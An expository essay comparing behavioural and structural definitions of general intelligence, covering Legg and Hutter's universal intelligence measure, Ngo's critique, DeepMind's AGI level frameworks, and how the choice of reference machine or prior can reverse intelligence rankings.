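# Defining general intelligence by what it achieves or by how it works, and what each definition can predict

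## What is a behavioural definition of intelligence, and what would count as predicting?

General intelligence is the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem, not just one. Psychologists have argued for over a century about how to define it in people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have needed a definition that also fits machines. The proposals fall roughly into two groups. A behavioural definition identifies intelligence by the results a system achieves and leaves open what produces them. A structural definition identifies it by internal parts or processes, such as planning, abstraction or a learning algorithm. We can use a behavioural definition to rank systems after watching them perform. Critics want to know beforehand what a new or altered system will do, and they doubt that any definition by results can help.

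The best-known behavioural definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They developed it by comparing existing definitions, and *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some are close to their own, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "Achieving complex goals in complex environments".

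Legg and Hutter set out the derivation more fully in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starting from ten definitions, nearly all by individual psychologists. David Wechsler, who devised some of the standard IQ tests, wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. W. F. Dearborn wrote of the capacity to profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham of the ability to solve new problems. All these definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an outside situation. Most also mention success or profit, which implies a goal, though they seldom name one. The stress on learning and adapting implies that the individual does not fully know the situation in advance, so skill in one familiar setting is not enough. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence in terms of an agent, goals and a wide range of environments.

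Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions for sharing a perspective, so the agreement among them is less impressive than it looks. Not all ten are purely about results. Dean Simonton's definition includes a set of cognitive capacities, such as memory and problem solving, that enable an individual to adapt and thrive. Legg and Hutter kept the thriving but deliberately dropped the capacities. Fifty-two experts had signed a statement describing intelligence as a general capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter replied that intelligence is the effect of capacities like these, and that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

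### Agent, environment, policy and reward

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far.

Their illustration is a coin game. The player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show no heads, one or two. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time, so always guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy does better. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads four times in five, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. Always guessing one then earns an average of 32 cents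 a round, while a policy that keeps count and switches to guessing two eventually earns 64. An observer has to vary the coins to distinguish between an agent that learns and one that happens to suit fair coins, which is why the range of environments matters.

Legg and Hutter formally define an agent by its policy alone, so a computer program and a person pressing buttons count as the same agent if they would respond the same way to every history of signals. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of pursuing cheese. Several systems may look the same when they do this, even though they work in radically different ways, and a single system may contain more than one algorithm for it.

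The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including some things most people would place inside the agent, such as the source of its goal. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the environment gives the agent reward, much as a trainer gives a dog treats, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal. Building a goal into each agent would have limited it to that one goal, and a dog or a simple program would not understand a goal stated in words. Legg and Hutter admit that their approach is a simplification, because human reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a goal system separate from both agent and environment. But an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum. The closest human example they can think of is taking drugs.

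A behavioural definition also depends on whether the body counts as part of the agent or part of its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs therefore belong to the environment. But the boundary can move depending on the purpose. In the chapter's example of driving, the driver's actions could be her pressure on the pedals, the torque at the tyres, her muscle twitches, or her choices of where to go. If the actions are muscle twitches, a driver whose leg becomes weak is the same agent in a harder environment.

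### What a definition by process would add

Psychologists have long used the word "intelligence" for both the workings of the brain and the behaviour they produce. Hans Eysenck distinguished the brain's anatomy and physiology, how these show in everyday behaviour, and performance on tests, but he called all three "intelligence" and added a different letter to each.

How much of an agent's internal workings a structural definition should specify is an open question. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes any agent by the sequences of its perceptions, internal states and actions. A definition modelled on the brain requires a machine to match people in all three. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, compares only perceptions and actions. Wang objects to the brain-based definition because flying and flying like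 a bird are different engineering goals. This is a good objection to copying neurons, but it does not apply to more abstract structural definitions. Such a definition could require planning or a world model, meaning information in an agent from which one can calculate the effects of actions on its environment, and either could run on neurons or on silicon.

Several recent papers criticise behavioural definitions for leaving all this out. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) asks how *g*, the general factor behind IQ scores that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests, would help anyone survive on a desert island, and how an ability to adapt determines the next move in a chess game. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) grants that Legg and Hutter capture adaptive success, but objects that their definition doesn't explain what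 internal organisation makes that success intelligent rather than accidental. By contrast, according to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. They conceded that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose, but held that performance should settle the question anyway. Performance may well settle whether a given model deserves the label, but predicting what the next model will do is a separate question.

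Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued for a structural definition in June 2021, in comments on his report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). The report is about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of ability that people have. A reader who posts as Linch had noticed that Ngo's version of Legg and Hutter's definition referred to doing well on "cognitive tasks", while theirs refers to goals and environments. Ngo answered that the two versions are equivalent, because an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense already contains a goal and so is a task. He had added "cognitive" because a casual reader might otherwise think that a physically stronger agent is more intelligent, when in fact the body is part of the environment and the agent only sends it instructions.

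Linch had a deeper worry. If intelligence is success by definition, greater intelligence can never be a handicap overall, but whether it ever is one should be an empirical question. An agent that can prove itself dim might win more trust from others and do better as a result, and it seems odd to have to call that agent the smarter one. Ngo agreed that a behavioural ranking might differ from our intuitive one in such cases, but he didn't think this was the main issue. He wrote that starting in behaviourist terms had been a good move when people were far more reluctant to discuss AGI at all, but that by 2021 the field could do better with a definition in terms of cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction. He thought such a definition would be much more valuable, even if it ranked every possible agent exactly as the behavioural one does.

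Two definitions can always agree without being equally good. Suppose two driving examiners rank every candidate in the same order. One counts mistakes, while the other assesses how far ahead the candidate plans and what she understands about braking distances. Only the second examiner can tell the weakest candidate what to work on, or has a basis for judging how the strongest will manage in fog. Ngo had made much the same distinction in the discussion of an earlier essay, *Realism about rationality* (2018), which contrasts momentum with evolutionary fitness. A commenter had objected that fitness is easy enough to define, as an organism's expected number of descendants. Ngo replied that intelligence can likewise be defined as expected performance on a broad suite of tasks, but that he wanted a model of how intelligence can or should work, and that specifying measurement criteria does not supply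 one.

Ngo did not have such a model himself, and in 2021 he said he had yet to write about the idea in much detail. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview by Filan (2022), he called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept". He said that memory and some kind of planning are surely components, but nobody can say which combinations of them add up to general intelligence. He hoped the concept would develop as the concept of energy did. People harnessed energy on a vast scale in the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it. Ngo is therefore comparing an existing definition with one he expects somebody to find.

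One reason to start with a behavioural definition is that it describes what needs explaining, which anyone can observe before having a theory. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People learn to build both, along with many other things for which no instinct prepared them, and they do so far beyond anything chimpanzees manage. (This observation is distinct from *g*, which concerns how people differ from one another.) A definition by mechanism depends on a hypothesis about how people do this. Suppose someone defines general intelligence as a search through possible plans, and psychologists then discover that people owe most of their range to something else. The definition would exclude people, the only clear example of general intelligence. A definition by results would still include them, but it restates the phenomenon without explaining it. Legg and Hutter's version also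 relies on some theory, because they assume that reward can stand in for any goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls this assumption the reward hypothesis.

### Three kinds of prediction

No definition, behavioural or structural, predicts anything by itself. Defining intelligence as planning and abstraction tells us what counts as intelligence, but not how well a particular planner will perform. Predicting that requires a lower-level theory, which derives what a system can do from facts beneath its behaviour, such as its architecture, training data, learning rule or internal computation. The complaint against behavioural definitions is that they yield only a post hoc measure, a score one can give only after observing the performance, and that this score is no use for forecasting. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what one is trying to forecast.

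Suppose a woman has just passed her driving test after forty hours on the streets of one town, and her instructor wants to know how she will do next week on other streets in the same town. This is prediction to similar tasks, which means forecasting how an observed system will do on more tasks of the kind already tested. The charge has little force here. Her forty hours of driving are a sample, and next week's streets come from much the same population, so the instructor can use ordinary statistics to predict how she will do without any view about what goes on in her head. He only has to assume that neither she nor the streets will change much.

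He may instead wonder how well she will drive on an icy mountain road or tow a caravan, having seen her do neither. This is prediction to new tasks, meaning kinds of task on which nobody has yet tested the system. The charge has some force here, and how much depends on whether being good at one task tends to go with being good at others. In people it often does. Legg and Hutter list predictive power among the marks of a good intelligence test, and note that IQ scores predict later academic performance, which is a different activity from answering IQ questions. But they also warn that the tests rest on the assumption that the person taking them has more than a set of special tricks for IQ questions. A machine could have only such tricks, and score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else.

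In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, so their results gave no reason to rate the machine lower. But Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Few would dispute this, even without a test. Their confidence comes from what we know about how engineers built Deep Blue and how people learn games, which a record of chess results doesn't show.

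Finally, the instructor may ask how the same woman would drive after taking a drug that no driver has taken before, or how next year's pupils will drive if the school replaces half the road hours with a simulator. This is prediction to changed or unbuilt systems, which means forecasting what a system will do after someone alters it or before it exists. The charge is most serious here, because the drugged driver and the simulator-trained pupils have no record to extrapolate from. Behavioural evidence can still help if others have undergone the same change. We can forecast the effect of three glasses of wine on a driver we have only seen sober, because researchers have watched many other people drive after drinking. With a new drug, there is no such evidence until somebody takes it, so the instructor has to turn to pharmacology, a theory of what underlies the driving.

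Legg and Hutter do something similar with their own definition when they compare a few toy agents without running them. One agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pairing of an observation with an action. Another keeps a longer history that includes its last two actions. In an environment that rewards only alternating between two moves, the first agent will miss the pattern because it cannot relate its present action to its previous one, while the second will find it. The definition specifies which quantity to compare, but Legg and Hutter predict the result from how the agents work. They add that with more complex agents, it is usually difficult to establish by theory which of two is more intelligent.

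## Why define intelligence by results rather than by inner workings?

An engine is anything that turns some other kind of energy into motion. Rocket engines, electric motors and a hamster's muscles all do this but have little else in common. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses engines to explain why the book defines intelligence by results. The book warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so its definition has to cover machines nobody has built yet.

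Yudkowsky and Soares then compare three things that do at least part of what intelligence does. The stock market predicts share prices. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price, so hardly anybody can predict most share prices better than the market. The chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate, whatever its human opponent tries. A human brain both predicts and steers. Yudkowsky and Soares think these three have too little in common for a definition based on a learning module or a deliberation module to fit them all.

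How much the market, Stockfish and the brain have in common depends on the level of description. The market consists of traders, Stockfish of code and the brain of neurons. But Stockfish chooses a move by examining possible continuations and assessing where they lead, and a human player does something similar with far fewer positions. The market's prices come partly from people thinking about companies, so brains are among its parts. A structural definition of the sort Ngo wants would apply at this more abstract level, where the three have more in common. The market and Stockfish are also narrow. They show that something quite unlike a brain can do one kind of intelligent work, but not that it could do nearly every kind.

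### What Carnot's limit adds to the analogy

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found a law that limits how much work a heat engine can do. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. The share it turns into work can be at most 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the hot and cold temperatures in kelvin. An engine running between 600 K and 300 K can therefore turn at most 50% of its heat into work, or 50 joules out of every 100. The limit is the same whether the engine contains steam, air or anything else.

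To see why, suppose someone built an engine that took 100 joules of heat from the hot side, turned 60 into work and gave off 40 on the cold side. An ideal engine can run backwards, like a refrigerator, using 50 joules of work to draw 50 joules of heat from the cold side and deliver 100 to the hot side. If we couple the two, the hot side ends up as it began, while the cold side loses 10 joules of heat, all of which becomes work. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, since no engine can run in a cycle merely by cooling its surroundings. The argument doesn't depend on pistons or valves, so it also applies to heat engines that nobody has built.

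It does not apply to all engines. A good electric motor converts over 90% of its electrical energy into motion. A hamster's muscles are at about 310 K in a room at about 293 K, so if they were a heat engine, they could convert at most 5 or 6% of their energy into motion. Muscle converts about 20%, so it must work in some other way.

Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that there is little to say about the insides of all engines. But physicists found a powerful law for a narrower class, heat engines, which they defined partly by how they work but abstractly enough to include both steam turbines and diesels. There may be a comparable class of intelligent systems. Even then, a law like Carnot's would only set an upper limit. We couldn't use it to work out how close a particular system comes to that limit, just as we can't use Carnot's law to work out how much a particular engine loses to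 friction.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (bringing about some outcomes rather than others). They chose this division because both have been studied mathematically.

Suppose an AI has to estimate the probability that the sky is blue, and its trainers reward it in proportion to the number it gave to the right answer. It will learn to give every answer an enormous number. If they require the numbers to add up to 100%, it will learn to exaggerate. When blue has an 80% chance, putting 100% on blue scores 0.8 on average, while an honest forecast of 80% blue and 20% grey scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) The trainers can fix this by rewarding the logarithm of the probability. The honest forecast then averages about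 −0.50 and a forecast of 90% blue about −0.54, while a forecast of 100% blue gets an infinite penalty whenever the sky is grey.

Other scoring rules also reward honest forecasts, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether we ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. The totals match because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. We can apply this score to a person, a neural network or a market without knowing how they made their forecasts.

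To judge how well an agent steers, we also need to know its goal. If Alice ends up with a pineapple pizza, we can't say whether she steered well until we know whether she likes pineapple. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone who chooses consistently between gambles with given probabilities behaves as if maximising the average of some utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is. Leonard Savage later derived probabilities and utilities together. The utility function can favour any outcome, so two equally skilled agents may steer to different places. Legg and Hutter avoid the need to know an agent's own goal by having the environment supply the reward.

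Defining intelligence by results supports some forecasts about systems that don't exist yet. Any system that becomes very good at predicting the view from a window will predict a blue, grey or dark sky, however its designers built it. We can also forecast that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human opponent without knowing which moves it will play. But both forecasts assume that the system is good at its task, which is usually what we want to find out about a new system.

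Prediction and steering are kinds of work that need not be done by separate parts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that predicting well often takes planning. A physicist may have to design an experiment, and may realise halfway through building it that she needs stronger magnets. We therefore can't tell from how well someone predicts and steers what mechanism is responsible for either.

### Why not identify intelligence with a mechanism?

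In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) reject structural definitions on principle. They take a mechanism to be a set of parts and activities with a particular causal organisation. If intelligence were a mechanism, any difference in that organisation would make it a different intelligence. But people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without any difference in intelligence, and an animal with a very different brain may be as good as a person at some task.

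Someone who defines intelligence by its mechanism might offer only a sketch of that mechanism, leaving out most of the detail so that many brains and machines fit it. Barack and Jaegle reply that a sketch of a mechanism isn't a mechanism, and they doubt that even an abstract sketch would fit every intelligent system. But a sketch may be enough for prediction. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines follows from the sketch "takes in heat at one temperature and gives some off at a lower one." Whether one sketch fits every generally intelligent system is an empirical question.

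Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does, and a student who is good at mathematics could solve some problems she has never seen. So a behavioural definition can cover more than a system's record. Calling a system intelligent in this sense makes a claim about tasks nobody has tried, and it is hard to find out whether that claim is true. Barack and Jaegle recommend testing the system in many different contexts. Such testing works well for ordinary glass because people have broken so much of it, but for a new kind of glass we would want to know something about the material.

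In *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo makes a more practical case. He wants a notion of intelligence that psychologists, AI researchers and students of animal behaviour can share, so it shouldn't favour one species, origin or mechanism. He proposes that a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. General behaviour is appropriate in many different circumstances, flexible behaviour changes suitably when circumstances do, and adaptive behaviour changes suitably in light of past experience. He doesn't count Deep Blue or AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as intelligent, even though they choose winning moves rationally.

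Coelho Mollo offers these features as symptoms of intelligence rather than a strict definition. He accepts that they may mislead us in contrived cases, such as a giant lookup table with a sensible response to every possible input. Once scientists have used the symptoms to identify intelligent systems, they can investigate what produces the behaviour. He hypothesises that the most general and flexible systems store information about the world in pieces that they can reuse, revise and recombine, much as we recombine words into new sentences. An animal that only has to find its way around may need no more than something like a map.

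This is a good answer to those who want to include planning or abstraction in the definition before anyone knows what produces intelligent behaviour. Coelho Mollo also accepts that research could prove them right. If one functional organisation turned out to be both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, scientists could stop requiring the definition to be neutral between mechanisms. Until then, his account identifies which systems need explaining, and any predictions will have to come from the explanations.

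### How AI researchers use the definition

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's best-known scheme for grading AI systems. The first of its six principles is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", so the scheme grades a system by how well it performs compared with people and, separately, by whether it does so on a narrow or a wide range of tasks. To count as general, a system has to meet the performance standard on most cognitive tasks.

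| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
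| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues give several reasons for leaving processes out of their definition. It is easier to measure what a machine can do than whether it thinks, and its abilities matter more for its effects on the world. Scientists also have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. And the neural networks behind today's language models succeed without learning as people do, so a definition modelled on the brain would exclude systems that work. But Morris and colleagues add that research into the internal computations of neural networks may eventually make processes measurable, and future definitions could then include them. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, acknowledged in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that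 there are important scientific questions about how these systems produce their outputs.

Stating the required results in advance also makes it harder to change the standard once a machine meets it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines master something once thought uniquely human, people decide that it never took real intelligence, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts. Morris and colleagues only partly guard against this, because they don't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions, observes that their test exists in principle but nobody has specified how to carry it out.

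A later and more specific DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and proposes comparing each system with a broad sample of adults on all ten. It defines every faculty by what a system can accomplish, although the list looks structural. Memory, for example, is the ability to store and retrieve information over time, by whatever means. The framework also includes planning among the abilities that support goal-directed behaviour, so a definition that mentions planning is not automatically structural. It depends on whether "planning" means success at problems that need foresight or a particular kind of computation. Legg is an author of both frameworks, and his definition with Hutter is also still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in a system's hypothetical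 Legg-Hutter score.

The *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, uses performance to argue that general intelligence has already arrived. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they consider. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They judged that leading language models had reached the first two tiers. As for what goes on inside, they point out that when we assess other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

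In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that we judge other people by their behaviour only because we already know a lot about what produces it. We can recognise fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if we knew that people had been making convincing fakes. Similarly, when a person answers questions, we know they have a human brain and assume they have no hidden phone.

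Maudlin is right that we rely on this knowledge, as we do when we trust an IQ score. We have less of it about machines, so we need to test them more widely. Chen and colleagues can reply that language models have already been tested widely, since we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Wide testing can make up for some of what we don't know about a model's inner workings, at least for tasks like the ones tested, but Chen and colleagues concede that we still don't understand those workings. Leon Bergen, one of the commentary's four authors, told Johnson that this lack of understanding matters more as the systems become more capable.

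### Does a billion dollars make someone more intelligent?

A definition by results may count too many things as intelligence. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, a post on an online forum, points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By Legg and Hutter's informal definition, the money would seem to make them more intelligent. The same goes for physical strength, charisma and friends in high places. A woman who loses her legs can achieve fewer goals in most environments, but nobody would call her less intelligent.

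A commenter on the post replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the world, and so belongs to the environment. In Legg and Hutter's formal definition, the agent is only a policy. The same policy faces many environments and may start out rich in some and poor in others. Giving it money replaces one environment with another and leaves its overall score unchanged. Legs and a driver's muscles belong to the environment for the same reason. It makes no sense to call a learning algorithm physically strong, though it might be charismatic if it had good social skills.

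This reply works for the formal definition. The post's author accepted that, but noted that Legg and Hutter don't mention the assumptions behind it in the paper the post cites, their collection of definitions. The author also doubted that the boundary is so clear for humans, whose strength, charisma and reasoning all depend on their bodies. A blow to the head and a broken leg are both bodily injuries, but only the blow is likely to change the policy. The commenter conceded that the boundary is fuzzier for embedded agents, meaning agents that are physically part of the world they act on, as all real agents are.

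Tools blur the boundary further. Barack and Jaegle adapt an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man with Alzheimer's disease wants to reach a museum in Manhattan. The street grid limits how lost he can get, so he eventually arrives, and a notebook of directions helps him arrive faster. Another man with Alzheimer's loses his phone in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, such as the notebook and the grid.

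Barack and Jaegle need to stop this context from including everything, so they suggest leaving out whatever is present for every kind of task, such as oxygen. But the man is also present for every kind of task. They acknowledge that they keep him in by presupposing that he is the agent, so we cannot use their test to determine where an agent ends. They also conclude that comparing the intelligence of agents in different contexts is ill-posed. If they are right, Legg and Hutter cannot put all agents on a single scale, even though all four agree that intelligence is not a mechanism.

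The boundary between a model and its tools matters when researchers test AI. Developers add instructions, tools and other software to a model, known together as a harness, and the same model can score quite differently with a different harness. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with a higher score of this kind to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If a test of historical knowledge allows web searches, it no longer measures what the model remembers. Burnell and colleagues still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its components and may not be able to separate them. They would also give the people in the comparison group the same tools. The resulting score measures the model and its tools together, and may be a poor guide to how the model would do without them.

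The forum post suggests another way to exclude the billion dollars. Intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans that suit its values, as well as carry them out, while wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. Someone who wants to prevent human extinction could spend a billion dollars on the wrong project, whereas greater knowledge would make her more likely to choose a better one. This distinction fits ordinary usage well, but to apply it we have to separate forming a plan from executing it, which requires knowing something about how the agent arrives at its actions.

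## Can a definition by results be made precise and quantitative?

Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition into a formula that gives every possible agent an exact score. But some exact quantities can't be measured, such as the number of hairs on Napoleon's head at Waterloo. Even a quantity we can measure may not help us predict anything useful, just as a house's number doesn't help us predict its price. So the complaint that a definition by results is imprecise is separate from the complaint that it predicts nothing, and much easier to answer.

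### From a sentence to a formula

The formula needs a number for how well an agent does in one environment. Total reward is the obvious choice, but which agent scores higher can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent settles at once on a way to earn 0.9 a round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900.

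Researchers often keep total reward finite by discounting future reward at a fixed rate, as economists discount future income. But the rate also determines how far ahead an agent should plan. At 5% a round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want such a limit, because some problems need more foresight than others. Chess, for example, needs more than noughts and crosses. They instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The expected total reward of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), then lies between 0 and 1.

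Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Environments with coin tosses qualify, since a program can compute the odds but not the outcomes. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones so that the measure rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. IQ tests reward the same preference. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next, and we mark that answer as correct because it follows from the simplest rule that fits. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

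Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, because they contain no pattern that a much shorter program could use. Program length depends on the programming language, so K is always relative to a reference machine, a general-purpose computer with a language of its own. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity. The universal intelligence of a policy, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

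Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every agent has a finite score.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. It might have thousands of rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An intelligent policy can also fail in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time. In the 13th round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. But the version with the gunshot takes longer to describe than the version without it, so it has less weight, and the intelligent policy should do better on average.

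Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It starts by treating each environment's weight as its probability. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the environments that fit what it saw. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess and chess has little weight. Nobody knows how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that we may not score far above some learning algorithms.

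No computer can calculate these scores exactly, because they depend on each environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. We may find a short program for an environment, but we usually can't rule out a shorter one. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all.

Legg and Hutter don't think this spoils the definition, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, even though nobody can check this. If they had defined it as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good reason not to define intelligence as a high score on a fixed test, since developers could build a system to pass that test and nothing else.

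### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is 2 bits long and the shortest for the market is 5 bits. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of market | Score of A | Score of B |
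|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 2 bits, market 5 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.225 + 0.006 = 0.231 | 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.100 |
| Maze 5 bits, market 2 bits | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.028 + 0.050 = 0.078 | 0.009 + 0.200 = 0.209 |

A leads on one machine and B on the other, although both agents behave exactly as before.

A well-known theorem limits how much complexity depends on the choice of machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if we give it a suitable program, so switching machines changes complexity by at most the length of that program. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a trillion bits, but they matter a great deal in the formula for Υ, where complexity is an exponent. Three bits were enough to change each weight in the table by a factor of eight, and 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

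### How to make doing nothing nearly optimal

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how much harm a badly chosen machine can do. They allow any universal prior, meaning any set of weights that gives every computable environment some weight. One of their examples, the dogmatic prior, can favour any policy that a computer could follow. To favour the policy of doing nothing, for instance, we add an environment that behaves like the original mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever acts, it gets no reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. We give this environment about 99% of the weight and divide the remaining 1% among all the environments in their original proportions.

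An AIXI that starts with these weights is about 99% sure that doing anything will send it to hell. It can only find out by acting, because the special environment and the original mixture predict the same observations while it does nothing. If it acts, it has a 1% chance of earning at most 1, so it can expect at most 0.01. It will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

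If we use the same weights to measure intelligence, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. This is because any policy that departs from it early on now gets almost no reward, while doing nothing gets no more than it did under the original weights. Early steps determine almost all of a policy's score because Leike and Hutter discount later rewards. The same construction can put any other computable policy, however foolish, near the top.

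The choice of prior can also bring AIXI's score down almost to the minimum. We pick a computable policy that scores close to the minimum under the original weights, then give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy, which makes AIXI follow it. We could also keep AIXI the same and change the measure's weights. We put nearly all the weight on a simple environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward for ever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that makes a different first move scores close to 1.

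AIXI fails because it explores too little. A program that predicts a sequence is shown the right answer after every guess, so it recovers from a bad prior after a limited number of mistakes. An agent observes only the consequences of its own actions, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

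### Can we rule out the bad machines?

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a machine like that. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but they found that natural choices made little difference to the simple agents they compared. One of their environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives sixteen times the reward that resting would give in that round. An agent that adds up its next two rewards will climb, while one that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom. It is hard to think of sensible weights that would rank the shortsighted agent higher overall.

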